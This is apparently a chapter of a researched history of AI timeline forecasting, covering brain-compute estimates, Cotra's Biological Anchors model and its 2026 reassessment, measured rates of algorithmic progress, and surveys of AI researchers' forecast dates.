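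Two months before he left Google in 2023, Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. His 2015 answer to Bostrom implies at least 55. He may have shortened his estimate gradually between 2015 and 2023, or he may have remembered his old view as closer to his new one than it was. Either way, he changed his mind a great deal.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that the models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

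A hardware forecaster would have used this ratio of a hundred to one to work out when models would catch up with the brain. Hinton was already impressed by GPT-4's performance, so he used the ratio to judge how efficient it was. The comparison would have meant little to him if GPT-4 had performed badly. He also said he was struck that PaLM, an earlier Google model, could explain why a joke was funny, and that identical copies of a digital model can share what each has learned.

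Hinton's inference about the algorithm is doubtful. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day for fifty years takes in about 550 million words. Language models of GPT-4's generation trained on a trillion or more, about 2,000 times as many. They may know more facts because they have read more, even if they learn less from each sentence than a person does. The number of connections doesn't show whether the algorithm or the extra reading is responsible, and neither Hinton nor anyone else had a good way to work out how many model parameters a synapse is equivalent to. What the models could do is stronger evidence for his revised date than the comparison with the brain.

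### Albanie's afternoon in the park

In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025), who evaluates AI systems at Google DeepMind, gave the name "Compute Theory of Everything" to the view that progress in AI comes mainly from more computation. He credited the view to Moravec's 1976 essay. He also quoted Moravec's 1998 claim that AI machines tend to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, and called it one of the most consequential sentences in the literature.

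Albanie, however, was persuaded by a working system rather than by Moravec. He used to design networks for computer vision at Oxford, and spent months building assumptions about images into their structure. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because, as he tells it, its makers had greatly increased the computation used in training. He spent an afternoon walking around the University Parks in shock, and found Moravec's essay only after he got back to his desk. He thinks engineers usually have to see scale win "in a domain you know too well to be easily impressed", and that hearing other people argue for the theory is not enough. In 2025 he watched colleagues who had publicly doubted AI start to use it in their daily work.

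This is one person's recollection, nearly five years later, in a letter he wrote partly to entertain. Albanie's main point is still believable, since a researcher has little reason to invent a defeat, but he is less convincing about the cause. Systems trained with much more computation usually also learn from far more pictures, so his defeat could have been due to data as much as to computing power. Moravec had the same difficulty in the 1990s when he tried to separate the effects of faster computers from those of better programs.

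Albanie also differs from Bill Joy, who read the forecasts first and had no program that confirmed them. Albanie saw the program first, and the old essay then gave him a general explanation for it and a reason to expect more like it. He now argues from hardware, as Moravec did. He does not expect progress to level off, because the machines due in the next few years will make those of 2025 look like "pocket calculators".

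*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post that quotes the letter at length, accepts that AI needs enough computation but denies that this is sufficient. It calls language models a limited design and argues that an intelligent machine will have to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with step-by-step symbolic reasoning. McCarthy had also doubted, in 1976, that computation was sufficient. Albanie's resistance had given way in a single afternoon, when a working vision system did one kind of task better than his own, but he was extending the lesson to everything else.

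## The Biological Anchors report and its reassessment, 2020 to 2026

Sutton and Sutskever could argue for bigger computers without knowing how much computing a brain does. Open Philanthropy, however, wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive, because it was funding work to make such AI safe and the date determined how urgent that work was. In 2020 two of its researchers returned to comparisons with the brain to find out. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does, and Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

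### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods:

1. Count the signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike somewhere between once a second and once every ten seconds. If each spike is worth 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.
2. Scale up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
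3. Find a physical ceiling. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
4. Compare the amount of information that moves around the brain with the amount that moves around a computer.

He concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21. His central figure is ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's from 2005. He was much more open than either of them about how uncertain his estimate was.

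### From running a mind to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be able to run a mind, whereas Cotra asked when a company could afford to train one. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, over a huge number of examples. As with Koza's searches, this takes far more computation than running the result, so her question leads to later dates for the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

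In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) wrote that the project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated computation as the key bottleneck, which replaced a vague question about AI with one about a quantity she could measure. Nobody knew how many operations it would take to train a transformative system, so she took six guesses from biology, the "anchors", and gave each a weight.

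Three of the anchors assume a neural network comparable to the brain, with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on about 10^13 examples. Running the network for one second takes roughly 10^16 operations. The anchors differ in the horizon, which is how long the network has to run on each example before its performance can be judged. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10^13 × 10^16 = 10^29 operations. If each example is a project lasting a year, training takes about 30 million times as many.

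| Anchor | What training is assumed to need | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs in its first 30 years | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^29 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback within 12 days | 10^32 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback within 32 years | 10^35 to 10^38 | 15% |
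| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after a human generation | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since brains evolved | About 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon figures come from multiplying Cotra's central values, but her distributions covered a wider range. She assigned the remaining 10 per cent of her probability to the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

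Some of the anchors are odd. In the evolution anchor, for example, nearly all the computation takes place in nematodes, which are tiny worms. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach of averaging the anchors (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). Averaging cancels out errors if each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. But these anchors are rival theories, at most one of which can be right, so their average mainly reflects how much Cotra believed each one.

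### A median near 2050

Cotra then estimated when a company could afford this much computation. She assumed that by 2025 someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run, and that this sum would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the output of the world's largest economy. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms is called effective compute.

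By 2050, 1 per cent of American output would be about $500 billion, which would buy 2 × 10^32 operations at the prices she forecast. If better algorithms had halved the computation needed every three years, those operations would be equivalent to 2 × 10^35 operations using 2020 algorithms. That is enough for the medium-horizon range but not for most of the long-horizon one. The full calculation gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

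The forecast mattered to funders. Alexander estimated that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and expected the report to affect millions of dollars in grants. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the organisation, called the report the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been arguing about such dates since he was a teenager. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) answered Cotra with an imaginary dialogue in which he debates one forecaster after another, beginning with Moravec in 1988. He admitted that one of the failed forecasts was his own 1999 estimate, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control.

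In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second. This confuses two forecasts in *Mind Children*. The book projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. But Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. Yudkowsky also dated the arrival of the hardware to 2008, although the Virginia Tech cluster had passed that speed by 2004. He is still partly right, because by 2021 researchers had owned such machines for more than 17 years without getting strong AI from them. But Moravec's date for the robots had not passed, so the book is a weaker example of a failed forecast than the dialogue suggests.

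Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't rely on the history, is that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third. McCarthy had said much the same to Moravec in 1976. The brain supplies only one data point, from a process that works nothing like engineering. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain also runs on 20 watts, and nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

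He inferred that brain-based estimates of the computing power required would usually be too high, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computing power. Cotra's model already included a term for better algorithms, but he thought it was far too small. If algorithms halve the requirement only every two to three years, a programmer using the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he found absurd. This was the most useful point in the essay, because people could measure how quickly algorithms improve.

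Karnofsky defended the report in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the method useful. He argued that if companies could afford to train a brain-sized network by some date, and if such training would work, a cleverer method could only bring transformative AI sooner. On this reading, Cotra's dates are closer to upper bounds than to best guesses. This answers the objection that engineers will find another route. But it makes the 10 per cent chance by 2031 hard to use, because an upper bound on the arrival date gives no reason to think an early date unlikely.

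### Nostalgebraist, and Cotra's revision

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough decades of growth any computing requirement becomes affordable, even that of rerunning evolution. He added in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander quotes both points in his second review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

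A rough calculation supports the general complaint that a few inputs decide the result. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute grows about 3.6-fold each year, so moving across the factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's signal-counting range shifts the forecast by only about seven years. As in the older forecasts, the growth rate matters much more. Algorithmic progress contributes to that rate, yet Cotra wrote that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

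In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median from the report's 2052 to 2040. Among other changes, she lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research and gave more weight to short horizons. She attributed the changes mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events.

### Alexander's reassessment

When Alexander reviewed the forecast again in February 2026, he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He thought Cotra had been right about most things, including that progress would come from ever larger training runs, and credited her with predicting the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. But she had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it had grown about 10.7-fold, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the difference came from algorithms,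 which had improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent she had assumed.

Cotra's slow rate came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, reasoning that many researchers had been competing on that task, whereas nobody could yet directly measure progress towards a transformative system. An older study by Katja Grace covered six other fields, and Christiano read it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

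Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. He cites later research in which measured progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the best AI systems work on hard ones.

The effect on the date is easy to see in a simplified model. Alexander put the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, to Cotra's requirement at about twelve factors of ten. If growth stays constant, the distance takes this long to cover:

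| Growth in computation per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.3 times (Cotra) | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| 2.8 times | 3.0 times (Epoch AI) | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| 3.6 times | 3.0 times (Epoch AI) | 10.7 times | 2032 |

The first row gives a date ten years before Cotra's own median, mainly because she expected growth to slow once spending reached its limit. Correcting the assumptions about algorithms alone accounts for about nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. About four of those nine years come from Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time, and the other five come from the choice of evidence.

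### The report card

Alexander took the corrected figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model, published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI systems speed up research and attract investment before they can do everything. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and his median was 2043.

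The report card appears to be the post *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which moves Davidson's model from about 2040 to about 2030. Its figures differ from the ones Alexander gave. It has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original model. It also makes two changes, while Alexander describes only one:

- With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, full automation of the economy moves from 2040 to late 2034.
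- With a lower training requirement alone, it moves to 2032.
- With both, it moves to late 2028. The post then allows for slower growth as training runs become too expensive, and ends up with a mean of 2030.

The better growth figures account for only about half of the change. The other half comes from a 5,000-fold cut in the requirement, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which Alexander leaves out when he says that Epoch AI's numbers give 2030.

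The lower figure starts from a guess about existing AI systems rather than from the brain. The guess is that the best systems of late 2024, trained with the equivalent of about 10^27 operations, could automate 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 per cent to all tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, and the post applies this estimate to the new starting point. The post says the 2.5 per cent is hard to ground empirically, and cites METR's early tests of AI systems on research tasks as suggestive evidence. A pessimistic scenario gives 2035; it starts from 1 per cent, needs a hundredfold more effective compute to reach full automation, and assumes that growth slows sharply.

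### The replies of 2026

A commenter on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten doubted that a bad parameter was the real cause, and suggested that social pressure might have fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not deceit. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, though by her own account events had little to do with it.

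Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom to choose, since only one study of algorithmic progress existed. Grace's study existed too, but his point still holds. The fastest halving time available to Cotra was 13 months, a gain of 1.9 times a year, and with that figure the simplified model gives 2037. The commenter replied that her revision had also changed about five other things, so she evidently could have found a shorter date in 2020. Both can be right, because the evidence on algorithms would not have led anyone to 2030, but the anchors and their weights left plenty of room for judgement.

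The report helped persuade another commenter of a date it did not give. The commenter had expected AGI around 2050, but got about 2030 after replacing some values in Cotra's model that they disagreed with. They called the report one of the main reasons they changed their forecast, and thought it had also heavily influenced Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

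Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had criticised the model two years after it came out. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. Alexander agreed that using ranges might have shown in time how much the forecast depended on algorithms, and might have given an early date a higher probability.

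Alexander was less persuaded by Yudkowsky. He wrote that deep learning had not given way to a new paradigm and that progress had stayed smooth, though he granted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050. Reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, arrived around 2024, but Alexander considered them too small a change to matter on this scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on Epoch's own index sped up by 90 per cent from April 2024. Reasoning models are a much smaller change than the paradigm shift Yudkowsky described, but they are a new way of using computing power that Cotra's inputs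 did not include.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The corrected rate is uncertain. The threefold yearly gain comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. It estimated, using its preferred method, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year.

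The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match something a model can already do. Developers can catch up by training a small model on a larger one's answers, but only if someone has already built the larger one. Cotra needed the rate for a system that nobody had built. A commenter on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong thought a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly fall was reasonable for reaching a given benchmark score, but too high for catch-up progress in general. The commenter also thought threefold was too low.

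Breaking the gain into its parts has not settled the matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds up the gains from separate inventions, using measurements by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that five well-known refinements together saved less than a factor of 1.5. The post includes a guess of another factor of two for tricks they did not measure. Most estimates also count better data as "algorithmic progress", which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer.

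In the simplified model, a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year from mid-2023 would move the date from 2032 to 2027 or 2028. Progress could also slow. A commenter asked Alexander whether hard tasks would eventually run out of easy improvements, as image classification had, and he did not know. Total growth has so far stayed near the corrected figure. A 2026 *Situational Awareness* scorecard judged Aschenbrenner's forecast to be on track. He had predicted that effective compute would grow roughly tenfold a year, half from hardware and half from algorithms. The scorecard relied on an audit that found individual models scattered by a factor of three on either side of the trend.

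### Forecasting without the brain

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring what AI systems can do. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, that trend already includes the effects of bigger computers, better algorithms and better data, so forecasters don't have to separate them. This approach was hardly possible in 2020, when the best models could do little that took a person more than a few seconds.

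In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra's comparisons with biology mostly did not respond to events, whereas a measured trend does. At one step, she estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever researchers had learned about algorithms in between. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

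The new forecasts use the same formula as the old ones, wait = T × log2(R/C). C is now a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, R is the task length at which AI would transform research or the economy, and T is the time C takes to double. In his replies to readers, Alexander put C at about six hours and T at five months. At that pace, models would be able to complete tasks that take a working month (about 170 hours) in early 2028 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the second half of 2029.

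METR's figures for C are uncertain, and R is again a matter of judgement. AI Futures, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own improvement once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Alexander thought AI might never need to handle tasks of a year or more, because people divide long projects into shorter ones and hand them on when they change jobs. One reader objected that people pass on experience that language models lose. If the right threshold is ten times longer than a forecaster assumes, the forecast date becomes about 17 months later, provided the doubling time holds.

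## What surveys show about the wider profession

Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra, most computer scientists never publish a forecast of machine intelligence. Polls, which go back to 1972, are the main evidence of their views. But pollsters have usually asked when machines would match people and rarely asked respondents to explain their answers. Judging whether hardware projections persuaded the wider profession therefore mostly means looking at how and when the predicted dates changed.

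### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

The earliest of these polls asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, how long it would take to build a system with the intelligence of an adult human. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, gives the results but not the response rate or the respondents' reasons. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers split roughly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and it is unclear whether Donald Michie ran the poll himself.

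The respondents answered two years before Moravec first wrote down his estimate of the brain's computing power, so their answers provide a useful baseline. They mostly predicted fairly distant dates. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of their predictions had not yet been proven wrong. The 50-year predictions came due in 2022.

Michie wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis. He based his own assessment of the field's progress on abilities rather than operations per second. He listed seven that an intelligent system needed, such as making plans and recovering when they failed, and found each in at least one experimental program. Generalising from examples was the ability researchers understood least.

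Michie also described a puzzle of McCarthy's that shows why a researcher might care little about speed. The goal is to use 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries arrangements one by one has far too many to check, especially on a larger board. But each domino covers one white square and one black, and the missing corners are the same colour, so a full covering is impossible. A program that uses this fact needs almost no computation. Michie was speaking only for himself, but anyone who thought all of AI was like the puzzle would have found Moravec's million processors irrelevant.

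### Who publishes a prediction

Published predictions tend to give earlier dates than surveys do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 of them and found that the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Their database seems to count Michie's poll of 67 researchers as a single prediction, with the same weight as one enthusiast's forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons why published dates lean early: optimistic people are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both reasons apply to the famous hardware forecasters, so their dates are a poor guide to what a typical computer scientist believed.

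The predicted wait of 15 to 25 years is also a little odd if the forecasts came from hardware. A forecaster who keeps the same estimate of the brain's computing power, and whose assumed growth rate turns out to be right, should keep predicting the same date, so the wait should shorten by a year every year. If people in different decades all predict a wait of about twenty years, they are either raising that estimate or not calculating the date from hardware.

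Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' and non-experts' predictions were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their public data do not record who was an expert, so the study is not evidence about whether experts predict better than non-experts.

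There is now some evidence that expertise in AI helps people forecast its progress, at least over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, but they did better than the general public and better than superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he found that his own forecasts were also too slow. Forecasting the next 18 months is also much easier than forecasting 2050.

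### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in which machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. The panel was also sceptical about a large-scale loss of control, and suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely.

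The survey's date makes it good evidence about how hardware affected researchers' expectations. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, so a researcher who trusted his method had a reason to expect something dramatic soon. The researchers surveyed did not expect this, though they might still have expected human-level machines eventually, without an intelligence explosion. Moravec could also have replied that hardly any of them had access to a Blue Gene for their experiments.

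Bart Selman, one of the panel's chairmen, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the mood in 2008 and 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

This is one man's impression, but it fits Hinton's and Albanie's own accounts, in which a working system changed their minds. Hardware still played a part. The designers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and earlier computers would have been far too slow. Cheap computing power can therefore change a profession's opinion even if its members have never read a hardware projection.

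The scepticism persisted in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey from that year in which 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. Yet 65 per cent said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, against 11 per cent who chose the first half, so some researchers evidently noticed the acceleration without expecting an explosion to follow.

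### Why the dates moved after 2022

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, ranging from people who attended conferences on general AI to the field's most-cited authors. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Some of these groups had chosen to spend their time on general AI, so the sample was not representative of the profession.

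AI Impacts has approximated a survey of the profession by writing to everyone who recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest edition, gives the forecast dates from all four editions, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes.

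| Answered in | Authors from | Respondents | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date stayed steady between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This is consistent with researchers basing their forecasts on projected hardware growth, since growth they already expected should not change the date. It is equally consistent with researchers not having thought about the question again.

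The drop between 2022 and 2023 is much harder to explain by hardware. The forecast date moved twelve years earlier in fourteen months. If computing power doubles every 18 months, twelve years is eight doublings, so to move the date that far, a forecaster would have to find the gap between computers and brains 256 times smaller than expected. If it doubles every two years, the gap would still have to be 64 times smaller. Neither computers nor the leading brain-equivalent estimates changed nearly that much in those months. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, during a period that AI Impacts called "eventful".

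Some of the drop may come from asking different people, because the 2023 survey added four venues. Non-response may also have skewed the results. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) objected that only 15 per cent of those invited had replied, and that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might have ignored the invitation. The surveyors found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but they could compare only characteristics they could observe in people who hadn't replied. For the 2024 edition, they invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. They suspect that this edition has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. That would matter a good deal here, because those researchers are the first to see the biggest computers and the newest systems.

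AI Impacts has also asked researchers about hardware, including how much past progress depended on it. The answers can show how researchers explain that progress, but not why they chose a particular date for machine intelligence. A respondent might credit cheaper computing with half of the past decade's progress without ever having compared a computer with a brain. Another might have moved their date because ChatGPT impressed them, and only then decided that hardware was the reason. A better test would show a hardware projection to a random half of the respondents and compare their dates with the other half's.

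### How much the wording matters

Each researcher surveyed gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To produce a single date, a statistician fits a curve to each researcher's three pairs and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. As an invented example, suppose three researchers put the chance of machine intelligence by 2040 at 90, 30 and 20 per cent. The mean is 47 per cent, so a forecast based on the mean would reach 50 per cent shortly after 2040. The median is 30 per cent, so a forecast based on the median would reach 50 per cent later, perhaps by a decade or more.

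The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. In the 2024 edition, the forecasts were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The two dates should be close, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the surveyors do not know why the gap is so large.

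The gap between the answers to the two questions has shrunk from about 105 years to 69 and then to 56. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put full automation at 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 one. Both questions produced much earlier answers after 2022, so the direction of change is more believable than any one date. Since a change of wording shifts the date by half a century, arguing about whether the profession's median agrees with Moravec's forecast or Cotra's is close to meaningless.

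### Is more computing power enough?

One recent survey came closer to addressing the old dispute between Moravec and McCarthy. For a report published in March, AAAI (2025) asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 475 people answered. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent called this unlikely or very unlikely. According to The Decoder, two-thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were North American.

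McCarthy would have been in the majority, judging by his 1976 reply to Moravec. But the result is weaker evidence against hardware forecasters than it looks, because few of them claimed that hardware was sufficient, and even Kurzweil did not. A respondent could also have answered "very unlikely" while agreeing with Moravec that researchers need fast computers to discover the missing ideas.

Nor does needing a new idea imply a long wait. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 52 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19 per cent thought current methods were definitely enough. Yet 22 per cent said AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The two groups must overlap. At least 18 per cent of the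 sample thought AGI needed a breakthrough and also that it was here or less than five years off, so some of them probably expect the breakthrough soon. (Some may just have answered carelessly.)

### The newest medians

The most recent large panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Half of 80 per cent gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

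| Answered in | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers polled by Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

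The 2026 panel gave a later date than the 2024 researchers, even though its definition leaves out physical work. The Cybernews survey in the last row has a tiny sample and uses the definition that is easiest to meet, so it is weak evidence of a sudden change of opinion over the summer.

All three polls closed before METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that some previously more sceptical observers had partly changed their minds that autumn. It also noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so most researchers cannot check the figure, which may soon change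 their forecasts.
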